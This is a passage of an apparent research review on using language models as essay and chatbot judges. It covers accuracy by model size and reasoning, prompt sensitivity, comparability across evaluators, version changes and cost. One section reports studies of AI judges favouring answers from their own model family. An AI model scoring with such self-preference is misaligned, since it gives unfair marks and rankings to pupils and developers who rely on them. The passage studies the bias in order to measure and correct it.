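| 0.6B, no reasoning | 64.0% | 44.5% | 47.8% | 51.5% |
| 0.6B, rubric | 71.0% | 44.7% | 44.0% | 51.7% |
| 0.6B, reasoning | 83.0% | 46.6% | 48.1% | 70.3% |
| 1.7B, no reasoning | 86.5% | 46.6% | 71.6% | 65.8% |
| 1.7B, rubric | 87.3% | 49.7% | 84.5% | 63.4% |
| 1.7B, reasoning | 93.0% | 60.1% | 71.7% | 86.9% |
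| 4B, no reasoning | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% |
| 4B, rubric | 93.2% | 68.9% | 95.3% | 78.5% |
| 4B, reference answer | 95.1% | 70.3% | 90.0% | 85.7% |
| 4B, reasoning | 96.1% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% |

Reasoning can make up for smaller size. The 1.7-billion-parameter model with reasoning beat the 4-billion-parameter model without reasoning by ten points on reasoning tasks and matched its score on hard chat. With reasoning, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged about 90% over the four categories. Norman and colleagues measured 88% for GPT-4o and 96% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same benchmark, though with different prompts. Reasoning increased the 4-billion-parameter model's computation to 1.5 to 2.5 times the original amount, while adding seven worked examples to the prompt increased it to 7 to 9 times and mostly helped less.

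The smallest model shows the limit. On hard chat and safety it did slightly worse than guessing, with or without reasoning.

In mathematics, by contrast, Laddha and colleagues found that ten-token verdicts were more accurate than reasoned ones for 8 of 13 judges. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on competition problems fell from 91.3% to 79.5% when it was allowed to reason. Its errors clustered on answers with partly correct working and a wrong result. In these cases, the judge followed the student's argument and accepted the conclusion.

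Whether the judges had the correct answer probably explains most of the difference between the studies. Laddha and colleagues' judges had it, so they only needed to compare two results, and further reasoning gave them a chance to make mistakes, whereas Jayarao and colleagues' judges had to work out which answer was right. Jayarao and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since a reference answer helped the 4-billion-parameter model nearly half as much as reasoning did on the reasoning tasks. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's results also fit, since their judges saw the correct answer too, and less reasoning affected neither their accuracy nor their leniency.

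The explanation doesn't fit every result. On general questions, 8 of the 13 judges tested by Laddha and colleagues did better with reasoning, although they had the answer key there too. Qwen3-4B's score rose from 71.4% to 94.6% on questions about what a pronoun refers to. The safest course for a board is to test judges with and without reasoning on its own material.

The results of Jayarao and colleagues are more relevant to essays, which have no answer key. They also tested the 4-billion-parameter model on a sample from M-RewardBench in 23 languages, not including Swahili. Reasoning raised average accuracy from 75.6% to 84.5% and helped in every language.

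### Whether larger models are more stable

A judge that gives an essay a 4 under one wording of the instructions and a 3 under another is partly measuring the wording. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested 25 judges on 880 items with pairs of equivalent instructions, such as asking whether a statement is "factually correct" or "accurate". Some judges change their verdict even when the prompt stays the same, so each judge also received identical prompts twice. The effect of rewording is then

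$$\Delta = A_{\text{reworded}} - A_{\text{repeated}},$$

where each $A$ is the share of items on which the judge gave the same verdict both times. A negative $\Delta$ means that rewording changed more verdicts than repetition did.

Rewording caused an average loss of 0.18 for scores of a summary's coherence and losses of 0.03 to 0.06 for the other three tasks, which all had two possible answers. Much of the difference comes from the five-point scale used for coherence. When Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the coherence scores to high or low, the loss shrank by 59%.

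Three Qwen3 models were compared to isolate the effect of size. The table shows agreement between the two wordings, followed by $\Delta$ where the judge agreed with itself often enough for $\Delta$ to be meaningful.

| Task | 8B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the statement true? | 85%, −0.060 | 89%, −0.042 | 95%, −0.044 |
| How coherent is the summary? | 56%, – | 58%, – | 70%, −0.272 |
| Which passage is more relevant? | 87%, −0.032 | 93%, −0.004 | 95%, −0.036 |
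| Which reply do people prefer? | 77%, – | 87%, −0.050 | 95%, −0.027 |

Bellibatlu and colleagues conclude from $\Delta$ that parameter count doesn't predict stability, much as Fu and Liu found no steady effect of size on consistency between languages. Yet the agreement figures themselves rise with size on all four tasks. Subtracting $A_{\text{repeated}}$ makes sense for isolating the effect of wording, but it also removes a weakness of the smaller models. On an identical prompt, the 8-billion-parameter model repeated its own coherence score only 73% of the time, compared with 98% for the largest. A board that wants the same essay to get the same mark cares about every change, whatever its cause, and by that measure the larger models were more stable.

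This pattern comes from one model family and doesn't clearly hold in others. On coherence, Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same score under both wordings 74% of the time and the smaller Claude Haiku 79% of the time, although Opus ran with more random sampling. Stable scores weren't necessarily accurate. The best judge matched the rounded expert score for coherence 45% of the time, while always answering 4 would have matched it 35% of the time.

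Other studies found small models very repeatable. Biskupski and Kleber ran 12 judges five times on the same prompts, and agreement between runs was always at least 95.5%. Smaller models such as Gemma 2 9B were slightly more consistent than GPT-4o. Norman and colleagues also found Qwen 3 8B highly repeatable, although it was very unsteady in *JudgeSense*. The difference may come from the tasks and how each team ran the model, so a board would have to measure repeatability on its own system.

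Qwen 3 8B was also the judge most affected by the order of the answers in Norman and colleagues' study. It chose one position about 69% of the time, even though each pair appeared in both orders. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters picked the second answer about 80% of the time. Larger models were usually less affected, but GPT-5.4 was more affected than GPT-5.4-mini. In Jayarao and colleagues' study, the 4-billion-parameter model gave the same verdict in both orders 91% of the time with reasoning and 83% without it.

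Laddha and colleagues tested stability more harshly by giving the judge a role. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 86.8% to 76.6% when told to be a supportive teacher who gives partial credit, because it accepted wrong answers with plausible working. Qwen3-14B changed by only 0.1 points. Phi-4-mini with reasoning on lost 12 points when told to be highly critical. A board that writes encouraging or severe language into its instructions could shift a small judge's marks without meaning to.

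### Following a complex rubric

Biskupski and Kleber tested prompts ranging from a basic instruction to detailed criteria and a step-by-step procedure. Models with at least 32 billion parameters scored highest with the more complex prompts. Except for Qwen2.5 14B, the smaller open-weight models did as well or better with simpler ones. But GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro didn't benefit from the complex prompts either, so the benefit doesn't depend on size alone.

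The safety results from Jayarao and colleagues suggest that the threshold can be much lower. A rubric defining a proper refusal raised the 4-billion-parameter model from 84.2% to 95.3%, well above what reasoning achieved, and it helped the 1.7-billion-parameter model even more. But in the paper's table, the smallest model fell from 47.8% to 44.0%, although the text describes the benefit as consistent across model sizes. With the rubric, the smallest model also failed to give its verdict in the required form in 6% to 16% of cases, depending on the category.

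The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Jayarao and colleagues wrote a separate rubric for each part of the benchmark, and the safety rubric specified which faults to penalise. A detailed prompt that adds procedure without such information may only give a small model more instructions to keep track of. Splitting the evaluation into small questions can also help, and with RULERS it brought an 8-billion-parameter model close to GPT-4o on essays.

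Longer material also causes formatting problems. When Biskupski and Kleber combined the step-by-step prompt with jailbreak records, each of which contains two questions and two answers, models of up to 32 billion parameters commonly returned a usable format only 74% to 85% of the time. A board that gives a small model a long essay, a source text and a full rubric will probably get some marks that its software can't read.

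A correct verdict can also come with a poor explanation. Biskupski and Kleber rated up to 98% of the explanations from GPT-4o and QwQ, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, as high quality, but only 80% to 86% of those from Qwen2.5 7B. Some of the small model's explanations were too general or didn't match its verdict. That would be a problem for a board that has to justify a mark when a pupil appeals.

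## Whether results scored by different evaluators can be compared

When two papers use different evaluators to score their chatbots, a difference in scores may come only from the evaluators. How serious this problem is depends on whether researchers compare the scores themselves, the gaps between systems, or only how the systems rank.

Suppose four evaluators read the same answers from three chatbots and give these average scores on a scale from 1 to 5:

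| Evaluator | Chatbot X | Chatbot Y | Chatbot Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4.2 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| One point stricter | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Narrower range | 3.6 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Different priorities | 3.7 | 4.0 | 3.1 |

The stricter evaluator lowers X's score from 4.2 to 3.2 for the same answers, so its scores can't be compared directly with another evaluator's. The gaps and the order stay the same, with X still 0.4 ahead of Y and Y 0.8 ahead of Z. On a real scale, a text that already scores the minimum of 1 can't lose another point, so gaps between weak texts would shrink. The evaluator with the narrower range halves the gaps but keeps the order, while the one with different priorities ranks Y above X.

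Differences in evaluator strictness leave the gaps and rankings between chatbots unaffected only if the same evaluator scores every chatbot. If one paper reports 3.2 for X from the stricter evaluator and another reports 3.8 for Y from the baseline evaluator, a reader who compares the two scores will wrongly conclude that Y is better.

### How much of a score comes from the evaluator

Mehrabi and colleagues measured how far scores depend on the evaluator and the prompt. Four open-weight models (Aya Expanse 32B, Gemma 3 27B, and Qwen2.5 with 32 and 72 billion parameters) scored about 36,000 texts from 1 to 5. The texts were translations, summaries, answers to questions and solutions to mathematics problems, in 27 languages. The nine prompting strategies, not all of which suited every task, included a plain prompt with a rubric, worked examples, step-by-step reasoning, an expert role, and instructions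 translated into the language of the text. The models produced 1.07 million scores in total. Apart from one set of machine translations, the texts were the datasets' own reference answers, so a good evaluator should have given nearly all of them high scores.

The share of the variation that goes with a factor $f$, such as the choice of evaluator, is

$$\eta_f^2 = \frac{\mathrm{SS}_f}{\mathrm{SS}_{\text{total}}} .$$

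$\mathrm{SS}_{\text{total}}$ is the sum of the squared differences between each score and the overall average, and $\mathrm{SS}_f$ is the part of that sum associated with the factor.

| Factor | All tasks | Translation | Summaries | Questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | 8.7% | 0.6% | 43.8% | 25.1% | 22.2% |
| Prompting strategy | 1.2% | 0.7% | 5.7% | 5.9% | 3.6% |
| Interaction of the two | 5.6% | 1.7% | 16.5% | 24.7% | 29.7% |

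The evaluator mattered about seven times as much as the prompting strategy overall. The same strategy also affected different evaluators differently, and this interaction accounted for more variation than strategy alone, so a prompt that makes one evaluator more generous may make another harsher.

The evaluator accounts for 8.7% of the variation in scores overall, but for a larger share on summaries, which make up only about a tenth of the scores. Translations make up almost half, and the evaluator's share there is only 0.6% because the machine translations differ in quality, which makes the total variation large. Without the machine translations, the share rises to 4.8%. The evaluator's share is large on the other tasks because the reference answers scored there are all about equally good. It would probably be smaller on ordinary texts of mixed quality.

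Gemma's scores are the clearest example of how comparing evaluators' averages can mislead. With the plain prompt, Gemma rated correct answers to questions 2.29 on average, while averages on that task were generally above 4.5. With the other prompts, its scores were in the same range as the other evaluators'. A researcher who tried only the plain prompt would have concluded that Gemma was a very strict judge or that the answers were bad.

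Translating the prompt also moved the evaluators in opposite directions. The table shows the change from the plain English prompt to the translated one.

| Language | Aya 32B | Gemma 27B | Qwen 32B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | +0.22 | +1.84 | −0.91 | −0.58 |
| Persian | −1.19 | +1.25 | −0.37 | −0.78 |
| Swahili | −1.20 | +1.33 | −0.49 | −0.06 |
| Yoruba | −2.16 | +0.76 | +0.03 | −0.02 |
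| Average of 19 languages | −0.32 | +0.83 | −0.20 | −0.10 |

Some of Gemma's gain may have little to do with language, because its scores with the plain prompt, the baseline for the comparison, were unusually low, and other changes to the prompt raised them too. Aya's losses could partly reflect bad translations, because native speakers checked the translated prompts for only some languages. But Aya's scores still fell by 1.19 with the Persian prompt, which native speakers did check.

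Mehrabi and colleagues acknowledge that reference answers create a ceiling effect, because evaluators have little room to differ when nearly every text deserves a 5. They repeated part of the test on real outputs from language models. Aya and the larger Qwen had almost the same average on the reference texts (4.35 and 4.31), but averaged 3.68 and 3.32 on the real outputs. Evaluators that look equally strict on excellent texts can therefore score ordinary ones differently.

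Human validation was also limited. Among the non-English texts, only translations involving African languages had human ratings, and the evaluators' Spearman correlations with those ratings ranged from 0.22 to 0.46. The translated prompt gave Gemma its best correlation (0.455) and Aya its worst (0.219), so for Aya the lower scores coincided with weaker agreement with human ratings. Without human ratings for summaries, questions and mathematics in low-resource languages, it is unknown which evaluator's scores were closest to people's on those tasks. The study also does not show whether the evaluators would have ranked competing systems differently.

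*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) found that models marking school essays differed enough in strictness to decide whether pupils pass. Twelve models marked 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on its scale from 0 to 1,000. The harshest and most lenient models were 219 points apart on average. Their correlations with human marks all lay between 0.47 and 0.56, so an exam board choosing a model by correlation would not have seen this difference. On English essays from ASAP, the spread between models was 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained human raters differed by about 1%. That comparison exaggerates the problem because the extremes of 11 models will be further apart than two people, but on a fairer measure of spread the models still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the trained raters.

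A model's strictness also varied with the wording of the rubric. When Sunkavalli reworded it, the models' order from harshest to most lenient barely changed in Portuguese (Kendall's tau of 0.89) but changed considerably in English (0.56). A correction for strictness that works with one wording may therefore fail with another.

### When gaps and rankings survive

A ranking of systems can be right even if many of the individual scores are wrong. If an evaluator's errors on single texts are random and typically about one point, the error in an average of 100 texts is about 0.1. But if the evaluator gives one chatbot's style an extra 0.3 points, averaging more texts won't remove that advantage.

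*Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reports a ranking that stayed the same when the evaluator changed. The researchers trained a small Qwen model to predict the scores that a judge would give its answers, and compared it with the untrained model and with an existing training method. GPT-5.4 supplied the training scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which had no part in the training, then scored the same answers. The table shows average quality on a scale from 0 to 1 for two of the four benchmarks.

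| Benchmark and judge | Untrained | Existing method | New method | Gain over untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, GPT-5.4 | 0.644 | 0.662 | 0.704 | 0.060 |
| HelpSteer2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.575 | 0.581 | 0.599 | 0.024 |
| HelpSteer2, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.682 | 0.691 | 0.718 | 0.036 |
| AlpacaEval, GPT-5.4 | 0.788 | 0.789 | 0.792 | 0.004 |
| AlpacaEval, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.637 | 0.643 | 0.660 | 0.023 |
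| AlpacaEval, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.828 | 0.829 | 0.843 | 0.015 |

All three judges ranked the methods in the same order on all four benchmarks. Their scores were not comparable, since Gemini gave the untrained model a higher score than Claude gave the best one. The gaps between methods were not comparable either. The gain on HelpSteer2 was two and a half times as large with GPT-5.4 as with Claude, while the gain on AlpacaEval was almost zero with GPT-5.4 and 0.023 with Claude.

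This is a fairly easy test for a ranking because it compared only three systems, all versions of one model. Each judge read the same answers from a single training run, so if that run happened to go well, every judge's scores would reflect it. No people rated the answers, so a mistake shared by all three judges could also go unnoticed.

Other studies have found similar stability with more systems. *Omni-Persona* (2026), a benchmark for personalised assistants, compared 11 models with GPT-5.4-mini as the judge and then with GPT-5.6-sol. It reports that changing the judge affected absolute scores more than the main ranking, though a second ranking was more sensitive. *NormasTCU* (2026) used relevance labels from LLMs to rank 15 search systems for Brazilian Portuguese texts, and on one measure these rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.79 to 0.87 with the reference ranking. Doğruöz and colleagues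 cite a 2024 study of ten Indian languages in which GPT-4's ranking of chatbots had a tau of 0.76 with the human ranking, even though agreement on individual scores was low (Fleiss' kappa of 0.31). Rankings can also stay stable when the language changes, as they did for grammar and fluency in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian.

The best evidence that rankings can differ between evaluators comes from Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*. They took 4,000 votes from Chatbot Arena on answers from nine chatbots from 2025, and had five newer models judge the same pairs in both orders. Before collecting the results, they predicted that the median tau between the judges' rankings and the voters' ranking would exceed 0.8, but it was 0.67. The table also shows how much more or less often than the voters each judge favoured chatbots from its own company.

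| Judge | Kappa with single votes | Tau with voters' ranking | Pairs of chatbots in a different order (of 36) | Extra support for own company's chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 | +15.5 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 | −10.4 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 | +7.2 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 | +10.1 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 | −7.4 points |

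A random order would differ from the voters' in 18 of the 36 pairs on average, so Luna's ranking was close to useless for predicting votes. Luna ran with reasoning turned off, and Han and Kim can't tell whether the model or the setting caused the poor match. The two larger Claude models matched voters less well than the smaller Haiku did. Correctness may count for more in their rankings than in casual voters' choices, which could make them better judgments of quality, but Han and Kim didn't measure correctness.

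Collecting more verdicts didn't make up for a judge that often disagreed with voters. Among the 23 pairs of chatbots with a clear winner among voters, Luna failed to reach a stable result that matched the voters' choice on 16, even with up to 100 verdicts per pair. Haiku and Flash-Lite matched the voters on 22 pairs with only 25 verdicts each.

Researchers without human ratings often repeat a comparison with a judge from another company and trust the result if the two agree. This can expose an unreliable judge, but two judges that agree may both be wrong. When Han and Kim paired Luna with Haiku, the conclusions that both supported were right for 7 of 8 pairs, compared with 7 of 14 for Luna alone. But requiring agreement left about two thirds of the pairs without a conclusion. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 pairs, including the one that both got wrong, so combining them added nothing.

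The result may differ from Zhang, Shan and colleagues' because the systems being judged were different. Three versions of one model probably write in much the same style, so judges with different preferences can still agree on which version is best. Nine chatbots from five companies probably vary more in style, so those preferences can affect the ranking more.

### Favouring one's own model family

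The last column of the table is surprising because Flash-Lite favoured its own company's chatbots more than any other judge did, yet its ranking was one of the two closest to the voters'. Voters had already put Google's two chatbots first and fourth, so extra support for them changed little. Claude Opus favoured its own company's chatbots less, but voters had put the three Claude chatbots last. Opus ranked Claude Opus 4 fourth, while voters ranked it seventh. Luna had no preference for OpenAI's chatbots, but it favoured Anthropic's by 24.5 points, which distorted its ranking more than any judge's preference for its own company did.

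A judge's preference for its own model family is hard to measure because that family may really write better answers. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested four open-weight families: Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Judges from each family compared answers from all four in both orders, but no model judged its own answers. The obvious measure of bias, how much more a judge supports its own family than the others, mostly reflected the quality of the answers. By that measure, Qwen, whose answers were the strongest, looked heavily biased at 16 points, while Yi, whose answers were the weakest, looked unbiased.

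Awuni and colleagues kept the answers fixed and changed the judge. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three, a preference of 7.6 points for its own family. The same preference was also 7.6 points for Yi, 8.4 for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama. Adding human judgments of quality to the analysis didn't reduce the effect. Changing the make-up of the panel altered 18.5% of the pairwise results compared with a panel that gave each family equal weight.

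One likely cause of this preference is familiarity. Text from a judge's own model family was about twice as predictable to it per word, and the preference shrank by 61% after the analysis accounted for predictability. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a medical study, supports the idea that judges respond to the text rather than the name on it. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than outside judges did, and hiding which model wrote each answer removed only about 8% of the bias.

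Evaluators don't always favor their own output, however. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports this preference for GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, almost none for older Claude models, and the reverse for Llama 3 8B. *LLMEval-Fair* (2025) found no family bias among judges from three companies, whose rankings had Spearman correlations of at least 0.847. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) tested four models on revising text to meet checkable instructions and found little or no self-preference. The bias seems weaker when the evaluator can check something definite.

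Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier studies overstated judges' bias towards their own answers. A judge that got a question wrong is likely to misjudge answers to it, whichever model wrote them, and some of these errors favour its own answer. They estimate that accounting for this could remove 89.6% of the measurement error. This weakens the claim that judges favour their own answers as such, but a ranking that favours models related to the judge is just as wrong whether the cause is shared mistakes or a preference for their style.

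This bias matters less for an examination board than for a company testing chatbots, because the board grades pupils rather than models. It could still matter if some pupils write their essays with a chatbot related to the evaluator.

### Most multilingual papers depend on GPT models

Research on languages other than English mostly reports scores from one company's models. Of the 33 multilingual or low-resource papers in a survey by Doğruöz and colleagues, 26 used GPT models as judges. Fifteen relied on a single model family, ten of them on GPT alone, and only three used open-weight judges exclusively.

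The papers that use GPT as a judge are not necessarily comparable, because their versions range from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1. When a paper uses only one judge, readers also cannot tell whether another judge would have produced the same ranking. This is a particular concern in languages that few models handle well, because the judge and the model under test may come from the same small group.

Twenty-three of the papers compared their judge with human ratings or known correct labels, but not always in the languages where they used it. One built a judge of dialogue coherence for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese and checked it against human ratings only in English. Another translated MT-Bench into Arabic and relied on GPT-4's agreement with people on the English original. A third treated GPT-4o's preferences as correct in 18 languages, including Swahili and Yoruba, without having people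 check them.

Doğruöz and colleagues make four recommendations:

- Validate the judge in every language where it will be used.
- Have people rate at least a small sample, report the statistical uncertainty, and document who the raters were.
- Check whether an existing metric would do as well, and use it alongside the judge if possible.
- Consider culture and subject matter as well as language, since a model may know a language but not its legal terms or local customs.

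Their checklist for authors also covers whether a paper reports results from several judges, but not whether it gives the exact model version or the prompt. Both would be worth adding, given how far Gemma's scores moved when the prompt changed.

### Evaluators that change or disappear

An evaluation may be impossible to repeat even when the paper gives the exact model version. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) documents how quickly commercial models go out of service. Google announced in February 2026 that it would withdraw Gemini 2.0 Flash, and shut it down on 1 June. Since 8 October, Google has redirected requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to version 3.8, which it discloses in its public changelog but not in the model's replies. Omar and colleagues used Gemini 3.7 Flash to test whether LLMs can replace human raters, so anyone who now repeats that test with the same model name will be testing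 version 3.8 instead.

In Sunkavalli's study, Claude Sonnet 4 marked all the Portuguese essays but none of the English ones, because its provider restricted access before they were ready. A dated version name can identify one fixed version, but it doesn't guarantee that the provider will keep that version running (*Silent Updates*, 2026). Han and Kim published all their judges' verdicts in case the judges became unavailable. Other researchers could then still check the calculations, but without those judges they couldn't add a tenth chatbot to the comparison.

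A new version can also mark differently. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and strictness differed within every pair, by up to 133 points out of 1,000. A board that switched between the models in the most different pair from one year to the next would have seen scores drop by 133 points even if pupils performed equally well. Calibrating on human-marked essays reduced that drop to 0.1 points. But agreement with human marks also changed in four of the five pairs, and adjusting the average can't correct that. Having both versions mark the same 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five changes in strictness, and the smallest took about 100 essays.

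Larger or newer judges aren't reliably better. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters brought a clear improvement among Qwen3 judges of increasing size, and no MiniMax release clearly improved on the previous one.

### What fixed open weights solve

An open-weight model protects a board from withdrawal and unannounced changes only if the board runs the model itself or controls the version that a hosting company runs. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 hosted models over more than four months, which found 37 suspected changes that the providers hadn't disclosed, 34 of them to open-weight models. An open model's name therefore doesn't guarantee a fixed evaluator. These counts don't show whether open models change more often than closed ones, because they depend on how many of the 189 were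 open.

Fixed weights don't make two evaluators comparable. All four evaluators in Mehrabi and colleagues' study were open-weight models, including the Gemma model that gave correct answers a score of 2.29. All four model families that favoured related models in Awuni and colleagues' study were also open-weight. If a board keeps using one of these models, its strictness, preferences and weaknesses in Swahili stay the same every year.

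The board will eventually want a newer model. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested three upgrades between models with fixed open weights, which scored machine-learning research proposals. They distinguish three kinds of change, each with its own remedy. If the whole scale shifts, calibration can correct it. If the ranking of the texts changes, the new evaluator has to score all of them again. If the new evaluator no longer distinguishes between texts, it should not be used for that task.

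Mistral Small 3.2 had the last problem. It gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific comments on each one and could separate good from bad in a test on code reviews. Qwen 3.6 scored proposals about a third of a standard deviation higher than Qwen 3.5. Zhang and Yang describe this as mainly a shift of the whole scale, but 37% of the proposals in the top 30% also changed. Random variation between runs explains some of that change. Still, matching the two models' average scores perfectly could leave many different proposals at the top.

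About 200 test calls were enough to tell which kind of change had occurred. The surest way to compare two years is to have one evaluator mark both sets of essays. A board with a fixed model can use either the old evaluator or the new one. If a provider has withdrawn the old model, the board can use only the new one, and only if it kept last year's essays. Similarly, other people can rescore a chatbot's answers from a research paper with a current evaluator only if the paper published the answers along with the scores.

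## Cost, and what small evaluators add alongside large ones and people

An examination board pays for an evaluator's computing and for human marks to check its scores. A smaller model reduces only the computing cost, but it can also do part of a larger model's work, vote in a panel, or make a small number of human marks more useful.

### What 100,000 judgments cost

Companies that host models charge by the token, usually with a higher price for output than for input. For $N$ texts with $T_{\text{in}}$ tokens of input and $T_{\text{out}}$ tokens of output each, at prices $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ per token, the total is

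$$C = N\,(T_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{in}} + T_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}}) .$$

Suppose an essay, its rubric and the instructions come to 1,500 tokens, and the evaluator writes 300 tokens before giving a mark. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) lists GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time, at $10 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. Each essay would cost 1.5 cents for input and 0.9 cents for output, so 100,000 essays would cost $2,400. Three smaller models together cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, so having all three mark every essay would cost $315.

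These prices are old. *JudgeLM* (2023) spent about $4,000 on 100,000 GPT-4 judgments, which it used to train evaluators. *Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge* (Alam, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports a cost of $0.35 per 1,000 texts for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, a small hosted model, or $35 for 100,000. Many of those texts were short, so essays would cost more.

The length of the reply also affects cost, though less than Laddha and colleagues suggest. They calculate that a ten-token verdict is nearly 800 times cheaper than one that uses the full limit of 8,192 tokens, but they leave out the cost of reading the essay. At GPT-4 Turbo's prices, 100,000 ten-token verdicts on these essays would cost $1,530, and the longest possible ones would cost about $26,100, or 17 times as much. The real difference would be smaller because few replies reach the limit.

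A board that runs the model itself pays for computing time instead of tokens. If a rented graphics processor costs $3 an hour and a small evaluator marks one essay a second, 100,000 essays take about 28 hours and cost about $83. A machine costs the same to buy whether it marks a thousand essays or a million, so buying makes most sense for a board that has steady work or can't send essays to an outside company.

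Human marks cost much more. If a teacher earns $30 an hour and marks ten essays an hour, each mark would cost $3. The 500 marks needed to calibrate and check RULERS on a new task would cost $1,500.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, 100,000 essays at 2024 prices | $2,400 |
| Three smaller models, 100,000 essays at 2024 prices | $315 |
| Small model on a rented processor, 100,000 essays (assumed price and speed) | $83 |
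| 500 human marks (assumed wage and speed) | $1,500 |
| 100,000 human marks (same assumptions) | $300,000 |

Once the evaluator costs a few hundred dollars, making it cheaper hardly changes the total cost of marking. Having teachers mark 1% of the essays would cost $3,000, more than having GPT-4 Turbo mark all of them.

### Sending uncertain cases to a larger model

A small model can judge the easy cases and pass the rest to larger models. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) tested this on pairwise comparisons. Mistral-7B judged each pair first. If its confidence was too low, the pair went to GPT-3.5 and then, if necessary, to GPT-4 Turbo. If GPT-4 Turbo's confidence was also too low, the system gave no verdict.

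This only works if the model's confidence is low when its verdict is likely to be wrong. The probability a model assigns to its own verdict can be a poor measure of confidence. On one dataset, Mistral-7B's probabilities differed from its actual agreement with people by 37 percentage points on average. Jung and colleagues instead gave the model several sets of example judgments, each from a different human annotator, and asked for a verdict after each set. They averaged the resulting probabilities, so confidence was low if the verdict depended on which annotator's examples the model was given. This reduced the average gap to 7.5 points.

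To set the confidence threshold $\lambda$, they used about 500 pairs that people had already judged. They started with a very strict threshold and lowered it step by step. At each step they calculated an upper limit on how often the accepted verdicts disagreed with people, and they stopped before that limit passed the level they were willing to tolerate, $\alpha$. The result is a guarantee that

$$P(\text{verdict matches people} \mid \text{confidence} \ge \lambda) \ge 1-\alpha ,$$

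which holds for at least 90% of the calibration samples one might draw.

The table shows results on conversations from Chatbot Arena. Costs are relative to one GPT-4 Turbo call per pair and include only calls to OpenAI's models, so Mistral-7B counts as free.

| Method | Target | Agreement with people | Pairs judged | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo on every pair | – | 77.8% | 100% | 1.00 |
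| Escalation up to GPT-4 Turbo | 80% | 80.2% | 77.6% | 0.22 |
| Escalation without GPT-4 Turbo | 80% | 80.3% | 68.3% | 0.13 |
| Escalation up to GPT-4 Turbo | 85% | 85.2% | 60.9% | 0.66 |
| The same, with five sets of examples | 85% | 85.8% | 63.2% | 2.85 |

The escalating system agrees with people more often than GPT-4 Turbo does, partly because it skips difficult pairs. People also found the skipped pairs harder, agreeing with one another 82% of the time on those and 90% on the others. Skipping them is therefore sensible, but somebody still has to judge them.

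Jung and colleagues report that, with the 85% target, their system cost up to 40% less than calling GPT-4 Turbo the same number of times per pair. With five sets of examples, however, it cost almost three times as much as a single ordinary GPT-4 Turbo call. A board that needs only modest confidence estimates would do better with one set, which judged nearly as many pairs as five did.

For a board that has teachers mark the essays the system leaves undecided, the share of essays judged matters more than the price of the calls. If the system left 39% of 100,000 essays undecided, marking them would cost about $117,000 at $3 an essay. Even the 2.3 percentage points gained from five sets of examples would save $6,900, which might cover the cost of the extra calls.

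The guarantee applies to accepted verdicts on average, so agreement for one group of pupils could be well below the target. It also assumes that the calibration cases resemble the later ones. Jung and colleagues calibrated the system on some chatbots and tested it on others, and it still met its target more than 90% of the time. They didn't test a change of language. A board that set the threshold on English essays would have no guarantee for Swahili ones.

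If privacy rules keep the essays on the board's own machines, the next step up has to be a larger open-weight model or a teacher. The version without GPT-4 Turbo suggests that a weaker set of models can still reach the target by judging fewer cases. However, that version included GPT-3.5, which is a closed model.

Another way to choose which cases to pass on is to look at the text itself. Cong and colleagues studied 17 open-weight evaluators on SummEval and trained a simple classifier to find judgments that were easy for people but hard for the models. These made up 23% of all judgments. The classifier used the words in the article and summary, their lengths, and counts of digits and negations. Given one such judgment and one other, it picked the right one about 63% of the time, against 50% for guessing. It did best on relevance, at 72%. The classifier is too weak to decide alone which essays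 a teacher should see, but it could be combined with the evaluator's confidence.

### Panels of small evaluators

Verga and colleagues had three small models from different companies (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5) vote on whether a chatbot's answer to a factual question contained the reference answer. The table shows Cohen's kappa with human judgments on three sets of questions.

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Average |
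|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 | 0.766 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 | 0.806 |
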